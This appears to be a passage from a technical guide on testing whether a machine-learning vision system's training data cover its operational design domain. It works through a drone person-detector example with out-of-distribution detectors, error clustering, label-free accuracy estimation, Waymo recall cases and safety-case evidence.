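Dry concrete has a normal flag rate and the network is accurate on it, which supports the claim that both the training data and the model cover this cell. But the result would look the same if the test photographs were near-copies of the training photographs, or if the labellers had started from the network's own boxes. A normal flag rate also does not prove that the cell has many training examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) warns that a system can meet few out-of-distribution inputs and still have very little data on rare but valid conditions. Testers should also count the training images for the cell.

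The detector scores images of concrete in rain as familiar, but the network is inaccurate on them, which only the labels reveal. The network may have learned this condition badly despite having plenty of examples. If a count finds hardly any training images of rain on concrete, the detector has missed a gap in the data. The labels could also be wrong, for example if labellers marked reflections on the wet concrete as people. Labelling mistakes would have to account for 32 of the 56 errors to bring the error rate down to 6 percent. A second labeller should recheck the errors and some of the images counted as correct, because rechecking only the errors can only lower the rate. Some images may also be unreadable because water on the lens hides the person.

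In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues tested their network and their detector, which uses four image properties, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and then on altered copies of the same images. In one case, the detector missed the change. They found the following rates.

| Test images | Flag rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 19% | 39% |
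| Fog, heavy | 95% | 29% |
| Random noise, heavy | 100% | 82% |

Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate but did not change the image properties enough to raise the flag rate. Anyone who trusted the detector would have blamed the extra errors on the model's learning. Another monitor, which uses the network's features, flagged 10.6 percent of the unaltered images and 17.0 percent of the blurred ones. It would catch few of the errors in flight, but across 2,212 images the rise is far too large to be chance, so testers who compared the two groups would have noticed it.

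The unaltered images also show why testers have to measure the normal flag rate. In the paper's example, each of the four checks cuts off about 1 percent of familiar images, so together they should flag about 4 percent. The detector flagged 19 percent of the unaltered images, and still flagged about 18 percent after the team's domain check had removed images outside the declared domain. One likely reason is that the training set had only 22 runways, so ordinary new runways looked unfamiliar.

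In the drone example, the detector flags dry grass as unfamiliar, but the network appears to be accurate on it. The network may have seen little grass and still recognise people on it, much as the runway network was right on 71 percent of images in heavy fog. The detector may also be badly fitted. A detector fitted to a subset of the training images that left out the grass flights would flag grass even if the network had trained on thousands of grass images. Counting the training images by surface would show how much grass the network had trained on.

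A faulty sensor can have the same effect. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate, and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit among the causes of shifted inputs. If all the grass photographs came from one drone with a badly focused camera, the detector might be flagging the blur and not the grass. Testers can check by comparing flag rates across cameras, flights and dates. If two cameras photographed the same grass and the detector flags images from only one, that camera is the likely cause.

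The model is inaccurate on grass in rain, which is also unfamiliar to it, and this combination is the strongest sign of missing data. But the other cells suggest that rain contributes more to the errors than the surface does. In dry weather, the error rate is only 0.5 percentage points higher on grass than on concrete, while rain adds 11 points on concrete. If the two effects simply added up, the error rate on grass in rain would be 14.5 percent. It is 22 percent, so grass and rain together add another 7.5 points. More photographs of dry grass would probably not help much.

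Testers can also check whether the errors within a cell fall on the flagged images. If 80 of the 88 errors in this cell are among the 232 flagged images, the error rate is 34 percent for flagged images and 5 percent for the rest, so unfamiliarity is a plausible cause. If the error rate is 22 percent for both groups, the detector is reacting to something that does not affect the network. Dario and colleagues' results look like the second case, because their detector flagged 20 percent of the unaltered images the network got wrong and 19 percent of those it got right.

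In other experiments, errors did increase with distance from the training data. Chen and Wang (2025) tested a bounding-box model on simulated street scenes in their master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*. The model performed worse as added noise moved an image's features away from the training data. Among noisy images with scores near the threshold, removing those that their out-of-distribution detector flagged improved the overlap between predicted and true objects by 24.6 percent. But the overlap rose only from 0.028 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was also failing on the images that the detector accepted.

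### Finding gaps that no parameter describes

A high flag rate shows that the images in a cell are unusual but not what is unusual about them. To find out, testers can group the flagged images by similarity:

1. Collect the flagged images, including those from flights that nobody planned to match the parameter list.
2. Compute features for each image, for example with a general-purpose network such as CLIP.
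3. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts images with similar features into the same group.
4. Look at some images from each group and name the condition they share.
5. Check that name against images outside the group.

The last step checks whether an apparent pattern in the flagged images is real. Suppose most of the flagged images of dry grass seem to show tall grass. Someone who doesn't know which images were flagged then records the grass height in all 400 images of the cell. If the detector flagged 135 of the 140 images with tall grass and 13 of the other 260, the flag rate is 96 percent for tall grass and the normal 5 percent for short grass. The testers can then add grass height to the list of parameters and count the training images for each height.

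Error slice discovery methods similarly find groups of inputs on which a model does badly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They computed CLIP features for every test image, including those the model had classified correctly. They then subtracted the average features of each image's class, so that the groups would reflect the surroundings more than the main object. They clustered the images and used a language model that accepts images to describe each group in five words.

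On 887 photographs of dogs, the method found nine groups, including puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs in snow, and left 53 percent of the images ungrouped. The classifier's accuracy was 90 percent overall and ranged from 71 to 96 percent across the groups. The 71 percent group, which the language model described as cluttered and blurred, had only 14 images. The Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 45 to 88 percent, and it was the worst of nine groups, so the result is weak evidence of a gap, though it is a reason to collect more such images.

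Alblas and colleagues then added five kinds of damage to the photographs: snow, rain, motion blur and two patterns of black bars. The classifier's accuracy fell to 38 percent. The method placed every image in a group but found three groups instead of five, because it combined snow with rain, and motion blur with one of the bar patterns. Its descriptions of the groups were roughly right, except that one included "indoor" for images that were often outdoors. The method can therefore show testers that something is wrong but may not separate the causes.

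The results were less useful on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos. The groups largely matched the videos, which the file names already identified. One group, with an accuracy of 44 percent, consisted almost entirely of low-quality footage from one video, but its description did not mention the quality. A drone team that clusters video frames may similarly get groups that match its flights. The researchers suggest subtracting the average features of each video instead of each class. This would also suit the drone better because its network has only one class, and subtracting the same average from every image leaves the distances between them unchanged.

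*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups only the images that the model got wrong. It measures success by Precision@10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to a known error group. It beat competing methods on every data set, in one case by about 65 percentage points, probably because correct images did not blur the groups. However, it works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "has wings", and then use them to choose an answer. Grouping errors also requires labels, but it is still worth doing by simpler means, because a team that groups only flagged images will never examine the failures on concrete in rain.

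Most of this evidence comes from models that give one answer for a whole image. *GH-ESD* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks mainly test such models, and that even methods designed for individual objects calculate errors per image. These success rates may therefore not apply to a network that draws boxes around small figures. Testers can try the method on their planted gaps to see whether it puts the removed images into a group of their own.

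### When labels are missing

At 400 images per cell, all 216 cells would need 86,400 labelled images. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled images instead. One of the simplest uses the model's confidence. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of a labelled set, testers find the confidence value that 10 percent of those images fall below. The share of new images below that value is the estimated error rate. This works only if a given level of confidence means the same on the new images as on the labelled ones, which is most doubtful for unfamiliar images.

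In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a general-purpose network to reduce this dependence. Their method, FRAP, combines that network's predictions with the model's own, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and uses the result in place of the true answer. They compared versions of FRAP with nine other methods on 18 sets of shifted images. The average gap between estimated and true error rates ranged from about 5.7 percentage points for the best version of FRAP to 14.9 for the worst method. No method was best on every set. On handwritten digits, the main version of FRAP was off by 12.4 points, while the simplest confidence methods were off by only 2.0.

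An estimate that is typically off by almost 6 percentage points cannot show whether the drone's error rate is below 6 percent. Li, Zhao and colleagues also assume that the classes stay the same and only the mix or appearance of the images changes. No amount of unlabelled data can fully confirm such assumptions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that any useful guarantee needs some control over how well one classifier could fit both the training and the test labels, which generally cannot be estimated without test labels.

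An estimator's assumption about what has changed can matter more than its method. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled examples of a kind that has become more common, and assumes that the population has changed but the same input still implies the same answer. Optimal transport matches new inputs to labelled ones and copies the labels, and assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the true answers have not. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

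| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded half the users as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both things changed, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method. The estimators were tested on tables of customer data, but a drone team faces the same ambiguity when hazy images could come from misty weather or a dirty lens. Leest and colleagues recommend checking records of how the system produced the data, which for a drone would include camera logs and lens inspections.

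In a coverage test, importance weighting also cannot estimate how the network performs under conditions missing from the labelled data. It can estimate the effect of more frequent rain, but if the data contain no wet grass, no weighting of the other images can reveal how the network performs on it.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for models that draw boxes around objects. It uses the overlapping candidate boxes that such a model produces before it discards duplicates. Confident candidates that agree on a location suggest a correct detection. The team fitted a formula relating these patterns to mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses objects or draws false boxes. For pedestrian detectors, the estimates were off by about 3.6 points on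 average, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for older methods. Fitting the formula requires labelled data sets, and the errors grew as the images became more degraded. An mAP estimate also does not give the share of images in which the network misses a person.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that needs no fitted formula. The method changes the weather or lighting in copies of an image and measures how well a model's bounding boxes overlap across the copies. The score is used to compare two models and does not estimate an error rate. On road scenes it agreed with a labelled comparison in 95 percent of cases, but only after the team set aside unclear images, including about 64 percent of those where the labels showed a clear winner. When a less strict rule kept two-thirds of the images with a clear winner, agreement fell to 75 percent.

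A network can also be consistent without being accurate. In the team's simplified model, a network that is right on each copy with probability p gives the same result on two copies with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so a network that is wrong 90% of the time looks as consistent as one that is right 90% of the time. The actual score avoids this by giving zero when the network draws no boxes. But most landing sites are empty, and a network that correctly finds nobody there also scores zero.

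*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports similar accuracy, with most estimates from the better method within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That method uses the label proportions in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could be less accurate if targets become much more or less common.

Without labels, testers can find where the training data look thin, but they cannot establish that a cell meets a 6 percent limit. The estimates are more useful for deciding which cells to label first. If the network's confidence drops in rain, a confidence-based estimate could give concrete in rain a higher labelling priority even though the detector flagged nothing unusual there. A few labels would then be enough to expose the problem. If the network misses people in 14 of 100 labelled images, the Wilson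 interval for the miss rate runs from 8.5 to 22.1 percent, entirely above the limit.

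## Deciding whether to change the data, the model or the domain

The developers still have to decide what to do about three cells in the drone test: concrete in rain (many errors, few flags), grass in rain (many errors, many flags) and dry grass (few errors, many flags). They can respond in several ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
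| Collect or generate data for the cell | Few training images of the condition, and an error rate that still falls as developers add more | Adding images that the model already handles |
| Change the model or its training | Plenty of training images, and errors on images that people can read | Choosing the new model on the test images that exposed the problem |
| Change the sensor | Errors on images that people cannot read either | Collecting more unreadable images |
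| Narrow the domain | A gap that developers cannot close in time, and a reliable way to keep the system out of the condition | Excluding a condition that users will meet anyway |
| Widen the domain | Labelled images from the new conditions that meet the requirement | Relying on a low flag rate |
| Add a parameter | A group of flagged or misread images that share an unlisted property | Adding the parameter without collecting data for the new cells |
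| Accept the gap behind a monitor | A monitor that catches most of the errors, and a safe fallback | Using a detector that does not react to the errors |

### Whether more data will help

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training examples would supply. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. If a raindrop on the lens covers a person, training on more photographs of this kind will not teach the network to find that person.

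Hodge and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" in an unusual way. They distinguish a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, from a semantic shift, in which the labels change, for example because a new class appears. They describe semantic shifts as knowledge gaps and, when they discuss reinforcement learning, equate those gaps with epistemic uncertainty. In the usual sense of the term, a covariate shift can cause just as much epistemic uncertainty. For example, they count using a vision model at night after training it on daytime images as a covariate shift, and training on night images would help that model.

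The distinction between covariate shift and new classes is still useful for deciding what data to collect. Wet grass is a covariate shift, so the drone team needs more images with the labels it already uses. If the drone also had to recognise dogs, the team would need a new label and probably a new requirement.

An ensemble can roughly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a person?", each network outputs a probability p. Its uncertainty is the entropy of p and 1 − p, by the formula given earlier for grey levels. This is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if p is 0.5. The entropy of the networks' average probability measures the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the rest is the epistemic part.

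| Outputs of five networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 from all five | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

More images should help where the networks disagree, but probably not where all five output 0.5. If all five output 0.05 and the shape is a person, both uncertainty estimates will be low even though the networks are wrong. The aleatoric estimate also depends on the networks' own probabilities, which can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

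A more direct check is to show labellers only the image and ask them to find the person, then compare their answers with the flight log, which records where the person stood in each staged photograph. If the labellers succeed on 45 of the 56 images of wet concrete that the network got wrong, the information is present in most of those images and the network fails to use it. If they succeed on only 10, the team needs a better view. A thermal camera or a lower approach could capture the missing information, which more data from the present camera would not supply.

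Developers can also plot a learning curve for one condition. They train the network on, for example, a quarter, then half, then all of the available images of that condition, leave the rest of the training data unchanged, and measure the error rate on the same test images each time.

| Training images of the condition | Grass, rain | Concrete, rain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 42% | 15.5% |
| One half | 30% | 14.5% |
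| All | 22% | 14.0% |

On wet grass, the two doublings cut the error rate by 12 and then 8 points. If every further doubling brings two-thirds of the gain before it, the next three will lower the rate to about 16.7, 13.1 and 10.7 percent. The level at which such a curve flattens out is

e − g₂² / (g₁ − g₂),

where e is the latest error rate and g₁ and g₂ are the earlier and later gains. That gives 6 percent for wet grass and 13.5 percent for wet concrete, where more images of the same kind would achieve almost nothing.

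The flattening level is too sensitive to small errors in the figures to rely on. If the middle figure for wet grass had been 29 percent, the formula would give a level of about 14 percent, and at 31 percent the level would be below zero. With 400 test images, each figure is uncertain by four or five points. Training results also vary with the random starting point, so developers should train several networks at each training-set size and average the error rates. They can then use the curve to judge whether the next batch of images is worth collecting, but not whether the cell will ever meet its limit.

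### Choosing which images to add

The team can also use a detector to choose which images to label and add to the training set. Few published figures show how much a model gains from images chosen this way, and the drone example shows why the gain may be smaller than expected. Assume again that half of the landings are on grass and 10 percent are in rain. The table compares 1,000 images drawn at random from operation with 1,000 drawn only from those the detector flags.

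| Cell | Random images | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, dry | 450 | 111 |
| Concrete, rain | 50 | 11 |
| Grass, dry | 450 | 747 |
| Grass, rain | 50 | 130 |

The flagged set has 2.6 times as many images of wet grass. But about three-quarters of its images show dry grass, on which the network is already fairly accurate, and almost none show wet concrete. Once testers can name a condition, they should photograph it. Flags are more useful for finding conditions that nobody has named yet.

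To find out what its detector contributes, a team can train three versions of the network. One uses the original data, another adds 1,000 flagged images, and the last adds 1,000 random ones. The team then compares their error rates cell by cell on fresh labelled images. Almost any extra labelled data may help, so the detector has contributed only if the version with flagged images does better than the version with random ones.

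Developers can generate images of conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph. Several of the generative methods that Hodge and colleagues review produce unfamiliar images for training a detector. Generating images to fill a gap in the model's own training set is harder, because each image must also look realistic and have a correct label. A team that trains on generated images of rain should still test the model on real ones.

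### The three cells of the drone example

For wet concrete, the team should first count the training images. If there are 4,000 and the learning curve is as flat as the one above, more photographs are the wrong remedy. The team should then check whether labellers can find the people that the network misses. If they can, the developers should change the network or its training, perhaps by raising the input resolution so that a person at 50 m covers more pixels, or by giving rainy images more weight. If they can't, the team should check the camera and its lens cover. If there are only a few dozen training images, the team needs more data for wet concrete, and the testers should train a copy of the network without rainy images to find out how much the out-of-distribution detector misses.

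The flags on dry grass are not a reason to change anything. This cell needs more labels, because the upper limit of its error rate was 6.6 percent after the correction for several cells, above the 6 percent limit. The testers can use the ordinary 95 percent interval if they collect a fresh set of images to check only this cell. If the true error rate is 3.5 percent, 400 fresh images would show that it is below 6 percent only slightly more than half the time, and 800 would do so about nine times in ten.

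The testers should also look inside this cell, because the detector flagged 135 of the 140 images with tall grass. If 11 of the cell's 14 errors are among those 140 images, the error rate is 7.9 percent in tall grass (interval 4.4 to 13.5) and 1.2 percent in short grass (interval 0.4 to 3.3). Testers who looked only at the cell's average of 3.5 percent would miss this probable gap. The team should add grass height to the domain's parameters, which splits every grass cell, and then collect enough images for each new cell.

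The network needs more training images of wet grass, but even if they removed every extra error that grass causes, the error rate would probably stay near 14 percent, the rate on wet concrete. It makes sense to deal with rain first, test again, and then decide how many images of wet grass the network still needs.

In the meantime, the operator could fly despite the gap and rely on a monitor. Suppose the drone diverts to another site whenever the detector flags an image. In the earlier example, 80 of the 88 errors on wet grass are on flagged images, so 8 errors would remain in 400 images, or 2 percent. On wet concrete, the detector flags 20 images in 400. Even if the network were wrong on all 20, 36 errors would remain, or 9 percent.

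This monitor would also divert about 22 percent of all landings, three-quarters of them over dry grass. A reliable rain sensor would divert 10 percent and keep the network out of both bad cells. Either way, separate evidence is needed that the fallback works. The drone must have enough battery to reach the other site, and if it is raining over the whole town, the other site will be wet too.

### When the declared domain does not fit its use

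Some gaps come from a badly defined domain. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain several ways this can happen, using a hypothetical learned component that works during takeoff. The component's specified domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

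The developers in this example have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The component that contains the model keeps the wider range, so it has to recognise a takeoff below sea level and pass it to another function instead of the model. The aircraft keeps its full domain only if that function exists and works. Aircraft do take off below sea level, for example from Amsterdam's main airport, which lies about 11 feet below it.

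The Mach 0.4 speed limit shows a different mistake. Heavy aircraft, such as cargo planes, often exceed it during takeoff. Kaakai and colleagues see two explanations. Either the developers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it when a cargo operator uses the product. In the second case, the domain should extend to about Mach 0.5. A coverage test within the specified limits would not expose the mistake, because its cells end at Mach 0.4. Finding it requires comparing the domain with records of how operators fly.

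They use "novelty" for data that lie inside the domain by its listed parameters but would lie outside it if the list were complete. Their example is a takeoff at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, for which the model gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. The domain lists altitude and speed but leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft moving at 100 metres per second is at Mach 0.30 at 0 °C but only Mach 0.28 at 40 °C. The same ordinary altitude and speed can therefore describe different flight conditions on a hot day.

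Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor in operation may be unable to detect such data. A detector that receives only the speed and the altitude cannot detect them, since both are normal. If a model takes a few numerical inputs rather than images, testers should not expect a detector to find the missing parameter. They have to look for errors that the listed parameters do not explain, and check them against other records, such as the weather.

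An odd result can also come from faulty data. In another example, a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, so an input from outside the takeoff domain appears to be inside it. The right response is to correct the data processing and check the altitude against an independent source, without changing the domain.

### Drawing the boundary from data

If experts cannot write the boundary down, developers might try to compute it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer a method for doing this with recorded operating conditions. Each record becomes a point with a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls off smoothly around it. For a single parameter, the score that record i gives to a new condition x is

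αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ × (distance / width)² ),

and the method combines the scores of all the records:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Suppose the drone team has two records, at altitudes of 30 and 34 m, each with a width of 4 m. An altitude of 32 m scores 0.88 from each record and 0.99 combined, while 45 m scores 0.02 combined. A condition belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold.

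The data also determine the widths of the curves. Records with close neighbours get wide curves that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones. The developers set the threshold using held-out records and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they know of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method narrows the curves of the most influential records until those conditions score below a strict limit.

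The resulting boundary can have holes and bends, which is an advantage over the tightest convex shape around all the records. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the data of a vertical collision-avoidance system and tested on points from that region. The convex shape wrongly included 54.7 percent of these points, compared with 4.2 percent for the new method. The new method's figure fell to 0.55 percent once the developers had marked the region as forbidden.

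They then compared the computed boundaries with known domains for a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 records. More than 99 percent of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 percent of valid conditions, the method excluded about 41 percent of the valid test points in the vertical system and 54 percent in the horizontal one. The 10 percent target applies to new records from the same source as the old ones, but the recorded flights had never entered large parts of the domain.

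Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes any dangerous conditions in the records and leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. The problem is worst for rare conditions, because isolated records get the narrowest curves.

If the domain were computed from the training data, wet grass would largely fall outside it, and the coverage test would miss that gap even though the drone still landed on wet grass. The method is more useful on records from a separate source, such as logs from crewed helicopters at the same sites. The testers can compare the boundary computed from those records with the written domain and investigate each difference. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert judgment, not replace it.

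### Safeguards

A low flag rate is never sufficient reason to widen a domain. If the drone team had declared only dry conditions and then run the detector on images of wet concrete, the flag rate would have been normal and the network would have seemed ready, although it misses people in 14 percent of those images. Flying higher can cause the same problem, because a person seen from 60 m covers about 31 percent fewer pixels than from 50 m. This hardly changes an image's brightness or entropy but may well cause the network to miss the person. Widening a domain requires labelled images from the new cells, in the same numbers as the old cells required.

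Narrowing a domain can make any test pass, so the team should state what each exclusion gives up and how the system will detect the excluded condition. In the example, excluding rain removes 10 percent of the drone's landings. If the operator has no rain sensor and no plan for those landings, the pilot or the software will attempt them anyway, and only the documented domain will have changed. Users also take products beyond their limits on purpose. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for US roads that someone imports to the UK.

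Each change also needs a new test. Suppose the developers train ten new versions of the network, each with a true error rate of 8 percent, and test them all on the same 400 images. If the versions make their mistakes on different images, the best of them will on average show an error rate of about 5.9 percent and appear to meet the 6 percent limit. The developers can use the old test images to choose a version, but they should measure its error rate on images they didn't use to choose it.

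The testers have to refit the detector after retraining, because the network's features have changed and the reference data now include the new images. They should also set a new threshold and repeat the planted-gap check. The flag rate for wet grass will then fall almost automatically. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the tenth-closest image may treat wet grass as familiar after a few dozen additions, whether or not the network has learned to find people on it. The testers should therefore look for a lower error rate on wet grass as evidence that the gap has closed.

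### Restricting operation or changing the software: Waymo in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, faced this choice repeatedly in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads from the cars' operational design domain. The change applied to 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

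The restriction took less than a day, but it depended on predicting where floods would occur. In May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Familiarity scores would probably not have helped with the April event, because the software had already recognised the water and the fault was in how it responded.

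Waymo restricted freeway driving twice before it updated its software to handle construction zones better, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made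 more remote assistance available for cars that entered such a zone.

Waymo began to resume freeway operation on 25 June, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported at the end of July that rider service was returning, beginning in Phoenix. The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. By the end of the month, it had issued a recall over the closed-lane problem that appeared to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, but it had not finished a remedy.

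The official chronologies of the two spring recalls cite events on the road, and no out-of-distribution test is known to have prompted any of these decisions, but the case is still relevant to the safeguards. The April events involved signs at ramps, the May events involved cones, and one November event involved police cars slowing traffic to clear the road. A tester who treated "freeway construction" as a single cell could have approved the June software on examples of signs and cones and learned little about the rest of that cell. Such events continued after the June software, but without the distance driven, the counts cannot show whether it reduced their rate.

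Another Waymo case shows the need for retesting more clearly. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

Waymo could restrict its cars quickly because it owns them and controls where they go. A manufacturer that sells its products has less control. It may be able to send out a software update, but a new limit in a manual works only if the owner reads and follows it.

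### The result in a safety case

Before release, the developers have to present their results and decisions to whoever approves the system, usually in a safety case. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. The coverage test can support several claims in the safety case, each of which depends on different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
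|---|---|---|
| The network meets its limit in every required cell | Error rates with intervals, from fresh labelled images | A new parameter, a new camera or a retrained network |
| The training data include the conditions in the domain | Image counts per cell, flag rates and planted-gap results | A sustained rise in flags |
| The parameter list omits no important condition | Groups of flagged images from unplanned flights, each with an explanation | A group that no listed parameter explains |
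| The network does not act in excluded conditions | Trials of the rain sensor and the fallback | Any landing in an excluded condition |

Flag rates support only the claims about the training data and the parameter list, and the evidence for the parameter list will always be partial. For the drone, an accurate claim would be that the testers searched a stated number of images from unplanned flights, using a detector that had found certain planted gaps and missed others, and explained every group of flagged images they found. The safety case should also record the team's decisions, including the remedies it rejected and the share of expected landings that each exclusion removes.

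The detector needs some assurance too. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for it early, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For a coverage test, the team could require it to flag about 5 percent of familiar images and at least 20 percent of the images from each planted gap. The team should archive the detector's version, reference data and threshold so that an assessor can reproduce the flags.

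How much more the detector needs depends on how it is used. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work because a learned detector has to be trained and assured separately, and would need a declared domain of its own. That objection is serious for a monitor in flight, where a missed flag can lead directly to an accident. Before release, the detector is one of several checks and the labelled error rates do not depend on it, so a simple detector with known weaknesses can be good enough, as long as no claim rests only on the absence of a flag. If the team later installs the same detector in the drone, they have to assess it again as a safety function, with requirements for speed and missed errors.

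Hodge and colleagues want developers to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life and to plan in advance what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge the impact and how to correct the cause. Kaakai and colleagues similarly want developers to analyse inputs that fall outside the domain during service, in case the domain should have included them.

The team therefore needs a rule for when flags in service reopen a decision. Suppose the drones make 200 landings a week and the detector normally flags 5 percent of them, or about ten. If the team reviews the decision whenever a week brings 20 or more flags, chance alone will cause a review about once in seven years. If the true flag rate rises to 12 percent, perhaps because a customer has opened a new site, each week will have about an 84 percent chance of triggering a review.

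A weekly total will miss a rare condition. If 1 percent of landings involve something new and the detector flags all of them, the overall flag rate rises only to about 6 percent, and the rule will trigger about one week in fifty. Over a year, the drones would collect about 100 flagged images of that condition among roughly 620 flags. The team should therefore also group the flagged images by similarity every few months, as it did before release.

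Failures like those on wet concrete will never raise the flag rate, so the team also needs to label a random sample of the images that the detector accepts. When someone reports that the model missed a person, the team needs to look at the cell where it happened.

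## What trials on aircraft and road vehicles found

Most of the drone's numbers so far came from invented examples. The real drone flew twelve times near Cochstedt in the first week of October 2022, and other teams have run detectors on runway images, street scenes and hospital scans. Nearly all of these trials tested whether a monitor can reject bad inputs during operation, not whether the training data cover the declared domain, but some of the results are relevant to both questions.

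### The DLR flights

Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone along the same waypoints each time, over two mock landing sites and six containers that represented buildings. Upright mannequins represented people. Between flights, the team changed the altitude, speed, camera angle and mannequin positions.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Within the declared limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
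| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical | yes |
| 3 | 20 m, last leg 30 m | 5 m/s | vertical | yes |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical, tape on the lens | yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | vertical | no |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | vertical | no |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | vertical | no |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted 45 degrees | no |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | vertical | no |

The first flight had no mannequins, and a power problem ended the seventh after two minutes.

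The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 people in them by hand. The team counted a box drawn by the network as correct if its overlap with a labelled box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Over all flights, precision (the share of the network's boxes that were correct) was 0.74, and recall (the share of people it found) was 0.51. On the images taken within the declared limits, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

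The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones. With a recall of 0.51, the network found about 349 of the 684 people and missed about 335. It found 87 percent of the people inside the domain, so at most about 400 people were inside it, and the network missed at most about 52 of them. At least five-sixths of the people it missed were therefore in images that the domain monitor would have rejected.

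The network still missed 13 percent of the people inside its own domain, and the paper does not break that figure down by altitude, speed or flight. The labelled images average about 49 per flight. If a flight had 49 images showing one person each, and the network missed 13 percent of them, the interval for that flight's miss rate would run from 6 to 25 percent. The team would have needed many more labels to find a cell where the network performs poorly.

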